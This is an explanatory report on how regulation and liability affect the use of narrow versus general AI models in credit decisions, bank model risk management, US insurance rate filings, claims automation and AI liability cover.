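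The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret, arguing that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could claim that it hadn't made the decision.

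In the second case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not, because she could not be expected to understand it. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

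The US duty is broader in that it covers refusals by human loan officers and requires lenders to give reasons without waiting for a complaint. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply if a person genuinely reviews each case. But the European explanation can be more useful. The applicant with 140 points could learn that she would have reached 180 if her card utilisation had earned 60 points instead of 20, or if she had earned full points for late payments. A US notice could list the age of her credit file as a third reason, although full points for it would have raised her score only to 160, well short of 180.

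A lender can calculate such alternatives for any model it can rerun with different inputs, including an opaque one. But they are useful only if trivial changes don't also alter the result. When Pratama and Tseng changed the inputs to their most accurate model by about 1%, the predicted risk of default moved by almost 8 percentage points on average. An applicant who followed advice from that model might be refused again because her income had changed slightly in the meantime. A language model might also answer differently if someone reworded the same facts. A scorecard's result changes only in steps the lender has written down, so advice based on it holds until the lender revises the points or the cut-off.

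## Bank supervision and the models that predict default

A bank that uses a model to decide on loans has to satisfy its supervisor as well as the applicants it turns down. The supervisor wants to know how well the model predicts defaults and whether anyone except its builders has checked it. Banks list, test, challenge and monitor the models they rely on, and call this work model risk management. On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced the guidance that had shaped it for 15 years, and left generative AI out of the new version. The obstacle to using language models for loan decisions is probably accuracy rather than this omission, because in published tests they still predict default less accurately than boosted trees. Foundation models built for tables do better, and the newest narrowly beat boosted trees.

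### How a bank checks a credit model

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that effective model development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. Suppose a bank has trained boosted trees to estimate the chance that a car loan applicant will default within a year.

Validators first assess the model's conceptual soundness. They ask why the builders chose this method and these factors, what data they used and how they tested the result. With a logistic regression, they can also check whether the weight on each factor makes economic sense. Boosted trees have no such weights. The guidance states that, for some models, measures of interpretability or a comparison with another model may be more practical than checking the theory. For example, a validator could train a logistic regression on the same applicants and investigate the groups on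 which the two models disagree most.

The next step, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 3%, the bank expects 300 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely shift the total by more than about 35, so 400 defaults would suggest the model is wrong. But many people lose their jobs at the same time in a recession, so the validators have to consider whether the economy changed instead. If the model still ranks borrowers in the right order, the bank can recalibrate it, which raises the estimates without changing the ranking.

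Throughout, the model needs what the guidance calls "effective challenge". The challengers must understand the subject, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing to get the model changed. A junior analyst who reports to the model's builder would struggle to meet the last two conditions.

Checking continues after launch because applicants, products and the economy change. The bank may then adjust the model's output or build a new model.

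All of this applies to models a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance. A bank would find that standard hard to meet with a general language model whose developer discloses little about its training data.

### The new guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the old guidance in April 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in the trade publication American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks' models badly underestimated losses and too few people had challenged them.

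The replacement guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13, keeps the main activities but drops much of the detail. The agencies removed the expectation of an annual review and the explicit duties of bank boards, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

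The guidance now defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, so a flat ban on car loans above $80,000 would fall outside the guidance. A credit scorecard should still be covered, because setting its points took statistical work, even though anyone can add them up.

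The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Management Solutions (2026), another consultancy, points out that the old text had no such threshold. A smaller bank may still need the guidance if it relies on many models or complex ones.

The new guidance is also explicitly non-binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of models. The old guidance was not formally a rule either, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was in fact one. How much freedom banks have gained will therefore depend a good deal on how examiners behave.

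### Two readings of the exclusion

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which takes actions as well as producing answers) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance defines neither term. Other AI remains in scope, so the exclusion doesn't separate narrow models from general ones. A foundation model for tables can serve many purposes, but it is probably in scope because it returns a probability and writes no text. A chatbot that drafts letters would be out of scope even without the exclusion, since it makes no quantitative estimate. The exclusion matters most for a language model that a bank uses to estimate a borrower's chance of default.

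On one reading, banks now have no accepted way to use such a model in credit decisions. A bank knows roughly which tests and documents an examiner will want for a scorecard, but for a language model it has to devise its own and hope they satisfy the examiner. Under the footnote, banks are still expected to govern excluded systems through their own risk management, and the American Banker piece predicts that examiners will ask how a bank tests, monitors and challenges them. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also argues that banks still have to deal with the risks. A cautious bank might keep its boosted trees even if a language model predicted slightly better.

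On the other reading, the exclusion exempts general models from work still required for narrow ones. The American Bankers Association, a lobby group, welcomed the guidance, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. The first American Banker piece agrees that applying the 2011 text rigidly to language models had slowed their use, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without replacing it.

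The second reading probably exaggerates the advantage, because the new guidance puts so little burden on narrow models that there is little to escape. Supervisors can act against unsafe practices involving any kind of model, and refused applicants must be given reasons whichever kind is used. The first reading seems closer to how a bank would behave when making loan decisions, where a bad model can lose a great deal of money before anyone notices. The second may be closer for drafting documents or answering customers.

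The agencies promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since.

By June, bank examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group gave them questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI, Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported. State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach to agentic AI, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). Harker thinks examiners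 already have some of the tools they need, as he explains in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026).

The OCC (2026) made the most substantial addition on 4 November, when it published a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The framework ranks risk by the consequences of failure rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments could therefore rank as riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

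The law firm Morrison Foerster's note *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no new requirements for banks ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). But its first component is a defined purpose, under which a bank may document what a system is and is not for, who may use it, which data it can reach and which actions it can take. The framework also treats some principles of model risk management as useful for generative AI, with adjustments for systems that vary their answers or that a supplier keeps updating. If banks follow the framework, they will have a first way to bring general models into credit, provided each model has a narrow permitted use.

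### Language models at predicting default

Rules may not be the only reason lenders use narrow models, which also predicted default better than general models in a comparison by AlMarri and colleagues. On LendingClub loans, boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.73, while the three small language models scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Combining the trees with the best language model gave a lower score, 0.70, than the trees alone.

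*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) reports a wider gap. In its first test, a GPT model told to act as a borrower with a given credit profile predicted loan status with an AUROC of 0.505, almost the same as guessing. XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, scored 0.643. Role-play is an odd way to ask for a forecast, so this result is weak evidence of what a better prompt could achieve.

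*When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) is a stronger attempt. On a public dataset of credit card clients, a language model given a few worked examples scored 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a random forest. Adding a conventional model's risk estimate to the prompt raised the language model's score to 0.78. Datta and Prahallad recommend this combination because it caught about 12 more of every 100 defaulters than the forest did. But a bank can also catch more defaulters with a forest by lowering the risk threshold for flagging a borrower, if it accepts more false alarms. The combination was no better than the forest at ranking borrowers, which doesn't depend on that threshold.

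*LendNova* (2026) describes a language model that its developers adapted to credit risk through six versions. The last version was still 3.63% behind the industry baseline on AUROC. The developers argue that a single language model could replace several models. They project that this could save millions of dollars a year in a market the size of Canada, but the saving has not been measured. A lender might still reasonably give up a little accuracy if the cost fell far enough.

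Language models unsurprisingly predict default less accurately than boosted trees in these tests. The trees are trained on thousands of the lender's own past loans, while a language model given no examples has only general information about borrowers. Newer, stronger language models are now available and may do better. A general model that can write code could also train boosted trees, but the bank would then be validating and using the trees rather than the general model.

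Language models have a clearer advantage when the evidence is text. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers and finds much work on analyst reports, company disclosures and news. Some researchers use a language model to extract information from the text, then pass it to XGBoost, which makes the prediction.

### Foundation models for tables

TabPFN is a foundation model for tables. Its developers train a neural network on large numbers of synthetic tables, so that it learns to predict the missing answers in some rows from the rows that have answers. A bank then gives the network a table of past loans with their outcomes and the details of new applicants, and the network estimates each applicant's probability of default. The bank doesn't retrain the network, because the past loans work like the examples in a chatbot's prompt.

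*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of such models on credit. It compared 33 methods on 14 datasets, which ranged from 1,000 to more than 532,000 borrowers and had default rates from 6.7% to 40%. TabPFN-3, the newest version of TabPFN, had the best average AUROC, at 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best boosted-tree program. The difference is small, but the researchers tuned CatBoost for each dataset and used TabPFN-3 without tuning. The original TabPFN was among the weakest methods.

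Baesens and colleagues also tested the models on reduced versions of the datasets, with few loans or few defaults. The first three rows of the table give the AUROC in those tests. The last row comes from the main comparison and gives actual defaults minus predicted defaults per 100 borrowers. TabICLv2 is another foundation model for tabular data.

| Measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
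|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC with 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| AUROC with 15% of borrowers defaulting | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| AUROC with 0.25% of borrowers defaulting | 0.718 | 0.715 | 0.683 | 0.689 |
| Defaults the model failed to predict, per 100 borrowers | 1.42 | 0.68 | −1.27 | 0.08 |

The foundation models' lead over CatBoost is largest when data are scarce, so they could be useful for a new product or for loans to large companies that rarely default. These smaller tests may overstate that lead, because the researchers did not tune CatBoost in them and made defaults rare by deleting defaulters from large datasets. A naturally safe portfolio might behave differently. Logistic regression, the easiest of the four models to interpret, overtook CatBoost when defaults were rarest.

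TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, a weakness that appears in the last row but not in the AUROC. In a portfolio of 10,000 borrowers, its average error would mean 142 more defaults than the bank expected. This hardly matters if the bank only ranks applicants, but it matters a great deal if the bank uses the estimates to decide how much capital to hold. Recalibration could correct much of the error. CatBoost predicted too many defaults on average, which is safer for the bank.

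The foundation models had a clearer lead at predicting how much of a loan the bank loses once a borrower defaults. TabPFN-3 explained 54% of the variation in those losses on average, and CatBoost 49%. All the comparisons used cross-validation, in which each model is trained on part of a dataset and predicts the rest, so they don't test how a model trained on data from good years performs in a recession.

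TabPFN would raise unfamiliar questions for a bank's validators because its predictions depend partly on synthetic tables that the bank never saw and partly on the past loans that the bank supplies as examples. Changing those examples in effect changes the model without retraining it, so the bank would need to control them as carefully as the model. A supplier may also change the network itself. Baesens and colleagues suggest that developers could produce evidence about a model's general behaviour once and share it with many banks, much like the voluntary file that the FDA proposed for foundation models in medicine. Each bank would still have to test the model on its own borrowers. Baesens and colleagues also warn that banks relying on the same few models would share those models' weaknesses.

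Accuracy alone can explain why language models have not displaced boosted trees, but not why logistic regression remains an important reference for banks and regulators, given how far it trailed CatBoost at a 15% default rate. Logistic regression presumably keeps that role largely because it is easy to validate and explain. Banks and regulators could resist foundation models for tables for similar reasons, since a gain of 0.014 may not seem worth the work of validating such an unfamiliar kind of model.

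Domain models trained on bank transactions could offer more, because they use information that a loan application leaves out. A sequence of payments might show, for example, that somebody's salary has stopped. Baesens and colleagues cite PRAGMA, whose developers report gains from training it on proprietary bank transactions and event histories. Outsiders can't repeat that test without the records. The comparison by Baesens and colleagues is easier to check, because only two of its 14 default datasets were proprietary.

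### What banks use general models for

The OCC's framework lists credit decisions among banks' uses of AI, alongside payments, fraud detection, customer service, operations and risk management. The framework uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so a boosted-tree scorecard would count as a credit use. The list therefore doesn't show that any bank lets a language model approve or refuse loans. Most of the benefits the OCC describes concern other work, such as serving customers faster, detecting financial crime and automating manual tasks.

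Industry commentary is no more specific. The first American Banker piece lists faster credit decisions as a worthwhile use of AI agents but names no bank that has let an agent make them. It also cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, while only 21% had mature arrangements for governing them. Those figures don't show whether banks use agents in lending. There is no good public evidence that a general model has replaced a narrow one in deciding on loans at a US bank, though a bank that had tried it would have little reason to publicize it.

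General models are more likely to influence lending through the information they supply. A language model could read an applicant's payslips or a company's accounts and pass the figures to a scorecard. If it misread a monthly salary as a weekly one, the scorecard would apply its points correctly to the wrong income, much as UpDoc's calculator could apply its rules to a misheard blood sugar reading. The new guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model. However, under the guidance, the quality of a model's inputs is part of its risk, so a validator checking the scorecard would have good reason to test the language model too.

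## Insurance prices filed with US states

A US car insurer usually has to show the state how it calculates every customer's price, whereas a refused borrower learns only the main reasons for one decision. The insurer files its rating factors and supporting statistics with the state's insurance regulator. The pricing formula is typically a generalised linear model (GLM), which combines the effects of those factors in a fixed way. Insurers also use boosted trees and language models, but mostly in work they do not have to file.

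### What the state checks

By law, rates for property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home policies, must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory (ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text* quotes a trade group's statement of this standard). The first two tests compare total premiums with total costs. Suppose an insurer expects to collect $70 million in premiums, pay $49 million in claims and spend $17.5 million on running the business. Its profit would be $3.5 million, or 5% of premiums. If claims were likely to cost only $35 million, the profit would be 25% and the state could call the rates excessive. If claims were likely to reach $60 million, the insurer would lose $7.5 million and might eventually be unable to pay its customers.

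The third test covers how the insurer divides the total among customers. The insurer may charge young drivers more if they cost more to insure, but it may not charge different prices to groups with the same expected costs. States also ban some factors outright, such as race.

Some states must approve rates before an insurer can use them, while others let the insurer use them before the state reviews the filing. A state can also refer a pricing model to a review team at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state insurance regulators. Two of the team's members describe its work in the presentation *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?* (Perez and Kloese, 2026). The review is free to the state, which still makes the final decision. Other states that have signed the same confidentiality agreement can read the team's reports, so one review can inform decisions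 in several states.

### One price, factor by factor

The table builds an invented price for a young driver who keeps her car in a garage.

| Step | Factor | Price so far | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base price | – | $600.00 | Whether the overall level covers claims and expenses without excessive profit |
| Young driver | 1.30 | $780.00 | Whether young drivers' claims cost about 30% more when the other factors are equal |
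| Garage | 0.90 | $702.00 | Whether claims on garaged cars cost less, and how the insurer knows where a car is kept |
| Territory | 1.10 | $772.20 | Whether the boundary follows claims costs or stands in for race |

The factors multiply because the GLM adds up their effects on a logarithmic scale:

log(price) = log(600) + 0.262 − 0.105 + 0.095

The three effects sum to 0.252, which corresponds to a price 28.7% above the base.

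An insurer doesn't have to charge what the model implies. Reviewers distinguish the indicated factor, which the statistics support, from the proposed factor, which the insurer wants to use. If the insurer proposed 1.30 for young drivers but its claims data indicated 1.18, the indicated factor would give this customer a price of $700.92, and the reviewer could ask the insurer to justify the additional $71.28.

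### Concert tickets as a rating factor

Perez and Kloese wrote a 40-page sample filing to show what can go wrong. They invented data on a million car policies, with 12 factors that affected claims and 100 random ones. They kept the three random factors that looked most predictive and relabeled them as recent purchases of a Fender guitar, a seminar for actuaries and Coldplay concert tickets.

The seminar and the tickets passed all three of the statistical tests in the filing, although neither had any connection with claims. About five in every 100 random factors will pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many factors the insurer tried, but the sample filing left that number out. The guitar failed every test, but its label in the model, "New Fender", sounds like a car part to anyone who hasn't read the definitions.

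Reviewers also ask for a rational explanation, a plausible link between each factor and the risk of a claim. The explanation in the sample filing was that people who buy Coldplay tickets often make poor decisions and so have more accidents. The filing also proposed charging customers whose purchases were unknown, about 30% of the total, as if they had bought tickets. A reviewer can easily reject both ideas, because the GLM lists ticket purchases as a separate factor with a number for each answer.

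Perez and Kloese then tested whether general models could find the filing's 30 faults. With a prompt based on the NAIC's checklist for GLMs, DeepSeek found 14, and versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT each found between two and five. They rewrote the prompt to cover faults the models had missed, and the four models then found between 10 and 14. The second round overstates the models' ability, since a real reviewer does not know in advance which faults to ask about. Newer models would probably find more. Perez and Kloese concluded that a general model probably shouldn't review a pricing GLM but could certainly assist, for instance by summarising filings that run to thousands of pages.

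### What changes with boosted trees

A simple GLM with 12 factors, each with ten possible levels, needs a table of 120 numbers. Boosted trees using the same factors could produce a different price for each of a trillion combinations. The garage discount in the example above is 10% for everybody, but with boosted trees it might be 15% for a young driver in a city and nothing for an older driver in the country.

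A reviewer could still test such a model's accuracy by grouping policies by predicted cost and comparing the predictions with claims left out of the training data. The reviewer could also ask for prices for sample customers, each factor's average effect, or Shapley values for individual predictions. But none of these would show every price the model might produce, and the reviewer could easily miss an unreasonable combination. States do not generally forbid boosted trees, and some insurers have filed them.

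Many insurers instead use complex models to look for patterns and then file a GLM. Boosted trees might show, for example, that young drivers of sports cars cost 15% more than the separate factors for age and type of car predict. The insurer can add a factor of 1.15 for that combination, and the reviewer can check it like any other.

This practice makes the final formula easy to audit, but not the search that produced it. A program that tries thousands of combinations will find some that fit only by chance, as the Coldplay tickets did. The insurer can guard against this by checking each new factor on policies it kept out of the search. In the sample filing, the charts comparing predicted with actual claims used the same policies the model was trained on, so they could not have shown which factors fit only by chance.

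### Rules, habit or accuracy

The filing rules favour GLMs without requiring them. Reviewers have a checklist for GLMs, while boosted trees are likely to bring more questions and a longer wait. An insurer that sells in 30 states may have to satisfy reviewers in all of them, so sceptical reviewers in a few states could discourage it from using an unfamiliar model.

The effect of habit is hard to separate from that of the rules, because actuaries and regulators have similar training and both are used to tables of factors. But competition should weaken habit. If an insurer charges $772 to a driver who should cost $700, a rival with a better model can offer her a lower price. The first insurer will lose customers it overcharges and keep those it undercharges, so insurers have good reason to want even small gains in accuracy.

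An insurer can use trees to improve a GLM and get some of their added accuracy without filing the trees. It would still lose a little accuracy if a few combinations of factors account for most of the trees' advantage, and more if the advantage comes from thousands of weak patterns.

Insurers do not usually have to file the models they use to handle claims. In the NAIC's survey of car insurers, published in 2022, about 70% reported using AI or machine learning in claims, compared with 27% in setting rates. The gap is consistent with filing rules holding back complex models, but the kind of data could explain much of it, because claims often involve photographs and written reports, which GLMs handle badly.

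In the surveys' best-known figures, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers were using AI or machine learning, planning to use it or planning to explore it. Because these figures include plans, they overstate how many insurers used AI at the time. A later survey of health insurers found that 84% were already using it. The car survey predates ChatGPT, so nearly all the models it counted were probably narrow.

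Filing rules seem the most likely reason that insurers rarely file boosted trees. The rules are probably less of a burden because insurers can still use patterns found by the trees in the models they file. Comparing the US with countries where insurers do not file their prices would be a better test of whether the rules are the reason. If GLMs were just as common there, the rules could not be the main explanation.

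### Whether a GLM counts as AI

In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin that sets out what states expect of insurers that use AI. By June 2026, 25 states had adopted it, a lawyer said at a meeting, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026). ProgramBusiness reported that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, had objected to the word "bias" in the draft because the legal standard is unfair discrimination.

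The NAIC then drafted questions to help examiners find out how insurers use and oversee AI. Trade groups heavily criticised the project (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Ten states planned to take part in a pilot (NAIC, 2026, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot*). California and Louisiana joined later, and the pilot began in March 2026 with 12 states. Some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire.

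During the summer the NAIC renamed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about the document's purpose. It is not a certification, a rating or a new law (PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*).

The supplement has four parts. An insurer first counts its AI systems and models in each area of its business. It may then have to describe its oversight of AI, give details of its high-risk models and list the data they use. For each high-risk model, the questions cover its version number, purpose, limits, testing and the date of the last test. These questions are easier to answer for a model with one job than for a general model.

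The early draft's definition of an AI system covered almost any program that makes predictions. In June a NAMIC representative asked whether predictive and rules-based models were in scope. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records that the working group in charge heard from actuarial organisations about GLMs in July.

The next draft, which the NAIC (2026) released at the end of August, describes GLMs as a machine-learning technique that can cause unfair discrimination and needs effective governance. But it counts them in a separate column from generative and agentic AI and from all other machine learning. An examiner who sees that an insurer uses only GLMs can decide to ask nothing more. (Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* also reports a broadening of the pilot.)

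Insurers can use GLMs for marketing or detecting fraud as well as for pricing. An insurer could reasonably object that the state has already reviewed its pricing GLM, but no rate reviewer has seen the others. And if a territory factor stands in for race, it does the same harm in a GLM as in a neural network. Counting GLMs separately seems a sensible compromise, because regulators can still ask about them while an insurer that uses only simple models may still face less paperwork.

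The working group planned to write two more drafts and consider the final one for adoption at the NAIC's national meeting in November. The draft makes the questions optional for states and keeps insurers' answers confidential. Examiners could therefore learn how many GLMs, generative models and other models each insurer uses, but the public might never see the totals.

### States with rules of their own

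Colorado regulates insurers' use of outside data and algorithms more strictly than most states do. A 2021 law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race or other protected characteristics. In 2023 the state set rules for how life insurers must govern these systems, and in 2025 it extended them to car and health insurers.

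In 2023, Colorado published a draft testing rule for life insurers that illustrates how a state could check the results. Insurers generally do not know applicants' race, so they would estimate it from names and addresses and then compare approval rates by race. If an insurer approved 90% of white applicants and 84% of black applicants, the gap of six percentage points would exceed the draft's five-point threshold, and the insurer would have to look for the factors responsible.

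A test like this uses only the decisions, so it works equally well for a GLM, boosted trees or a language model. It would favor narrow models much less than a review of each factor does. Errors in the estimates of race could still hide a real gap.

Other states are still deciding what to do. In November 2026, California's insurance department asked insurers about their use of AI and announced a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and in claims (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 4 December 2026). The proposal would also require insurers to have a way to stop AI from taking unauthorised actions, a risk that comes mainly from agents and hardly applies to a pricing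 formula.

Many insurers buy their models from other companies. The NAIC has drafted a framework under which sellers of pricing and underwriting models could have to document each model's purpose, assumptions, inputs, limits and performance, PYMNTS reports. Insurers would still be responsible for testing the models. Commenters on the draft were concerned about the confidentiality of sellers' filings and about asking sellers to certify compliance they cannot control, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). The second concern would be especially serious for the developer of a general model, which may not know that an insurer is using its model to set prices.

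### General models in claims

Language models have an obvious use in claims handling, where staff read accident reports, medical records and letters. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC's working group in August that insurers use AI to summarise claims for their staff. In underwriting, insurers usually told him either that they did not use AI or that they monitored it. Those that used it typically had it turn documents into structured data. AI agents were mostly in early pilots, often as chatbots for common questions or as research assistants. Imsirovic based this largely on conversations with insurers, so his account is a rough guide.

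Jim DeMarco of Microsoft, which sells AI to insurers, told the NAIC committee that tools for guiding claims and underwriting staff were already proven. He said fully automated claims handling was advancing but incomplete, particularly for decisions that go against the customer, where Microsoft recommends keeping a person involved. He saw more interest in automating underwriting than in automating claims. General models have therefore gone further in claims than in filed prices, but mainly to assist staff.

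According to DeMarco, AI first processed a claim without a person in 2023, when it took two seconds to handle a UK claim for a stolen bicycle. An insurer can limit the danger to customers by letting software approve small claims but not refuse any. At worst, the insurer then pays a claim it shouldn't, and a person still handles refusals, which are the decisions most likely to end in court.

Customers' preferences may also slow automation. DeMarco described a car insurer that used AI to take the first report of an accident and found that 35% of customers immediately asked for a person. Florida's insurance commissioner described a scenario in which a health insurer's nearly fully automated process gave more accurate results than the usual one. Most people he discussed it with still preferred substantial human involvement, even if the results were worse.

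### The nH Predict lawsuit

One of the best-known disputes over automated claims decisions concerns a narrow model called nH Predict. It uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. The model came from naviHealth, a company owned by the health insurer UnitedHealth.

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the insurer used a tool's predictions in place of doctors' judgment to end payment for care that patients still needed, and that staff risked discipline for departing from the predictions. They also alleged that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

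Even if the 90% figure is correct, it is not the model's error rate, because few patients appeal and those with strong cases are probably more likely to. It would still be a worrying sign about the refusals that nobody challenged.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. That ruling did not decide how UnitedHealth had used the tool.

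The allegations describe a risk that remains even if a narrow model is accurate. Suppose a model correctly predicts that half of patients with a certain injury will need no more than 17 days of care. The other half will need longer, so an insurer that stopped paying after day 17 would cut off half the patients too early. Accuracy tests would not detect this, because the predictions would be right. An auditor would have to compare the dates on which payments stopped with the predicted dates, and check what doctors had recommended for each patient.

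## Liability and insurance cover for AI errors

A company that sells or uses AI may have to compensate the people its mistakes harm, as the families suing UnitedHealth are demanding. Liability could favour narrow models, because a defined task makes it easier to establish who was at fault and estimate likely losses. The maker of one narrow medical test has accepted liability for its results, while many US insurers have prepared clauses that exclude injuries caused by generative AI. But specialist insurers cover some AI agents that hold open-ended conversations, and a few of the new exclusions are broad enough to apply to narrow models too.

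### An eye test whose maker accepts liability

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Medical societies recommend a yearly eye exam for people with diabetes, but many miss it, partly because eye specialists are scarce. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, lets a primary care clinic do the test. A trained operator photographs both eyes, and the software determines whether the patient has more than mild disease and needs to see a specialist, without a doctor reading the photographs. The FDA authorised the software in April 2018 through the De Novo route.

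The trial behind that decision, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of the eye disease. Specialist graders judged the same patients from more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, against targets of 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be below the 85% target. The software could analyse the photographs of 96.1% of patients.

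These numbers let a maker or an insurer estimate the cost of mistakes. In the trial, 23.8% of patients had the disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the software would miss about 30 cases and wrongly refer about 71 healthy people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one missed case in 200 leads to a successful claim and that each claim costs $200,000. A missed case then costs $1,000 on average, and

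expected cost per test = share with disease × share of cases missed × cost of a missed case = 0.238 × 0.128 × $1,000 ≈ $30

The confidence interval for sensitivity gives a range of $21 to $43, which a maker could add to the price of the test. The same calculation for a general chatbot would require knowing which kinds of questions people would ask it, and the error rate and cost of errors for each kind.

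The stated use also helps to assign blame. If a clinic uses the wrong camera, or fails to refer one of the 4% of patients whose photographs the software cannot analyse, the clinic is clearly at fault. Blame for a missed case is harder to assign, because the trial showed that the software will miss some cases even when it works as designed, and a court might not call that negligence. The manufacturer's promise to accept liability matters in such cases. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer assumes liability by contract in place of the clinicians, and calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional.

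A contract between a clinic and the maker of an AI tool can settle which of them pays for the tool's errors, but it doesn't stop a patient from suing the clinic. If the maker agrees to pay, the clinic is protected only up to the amount that the maker or its insurer can afford.

LumineticsCore's maker probably promised to accept liability as much because the software works without a doctor as because its task is narrow. A clinic would be reluctant to buy an answer that its own staff could not check if it also had to pay when the answer was wrong. With Scaida, a radiologist reads every head scan anyway, so the maker can argue that the radiologist should have caught a bleed the software missed. If a narrow task were enough to make liability manageable, more makers of narrow products would probably have made the same promise.

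It isn't clear that the promise has led to wide use. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to the same review. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that more than 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes. If each of 1,000 clinics tested 1,000 patients a year, a generous guess, the software would reach about 3% of Americans with diagnosed diabetes. The number of clinics also doesn't show how often health insurers pay for the test. A clinic that loses money on each test has little reason to offer it, whoever carries the liability.

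The maker has since adapted the system to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph of each eye instead of two. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the maker funded at eight primary care practices in 2023. Whoever carries the liability can use the new error rates in the same calculation.

### Why insurers began to exclude generative AI

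Until recently, most US business insurance policies did not mention AI. If a policy covered an injury, the insurer generally had to pay even if AI had helped cause it. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with the "silent cyber" losses of twenty years ago, when insurers had to pay for hacking that they had not accounted for in their premiums.

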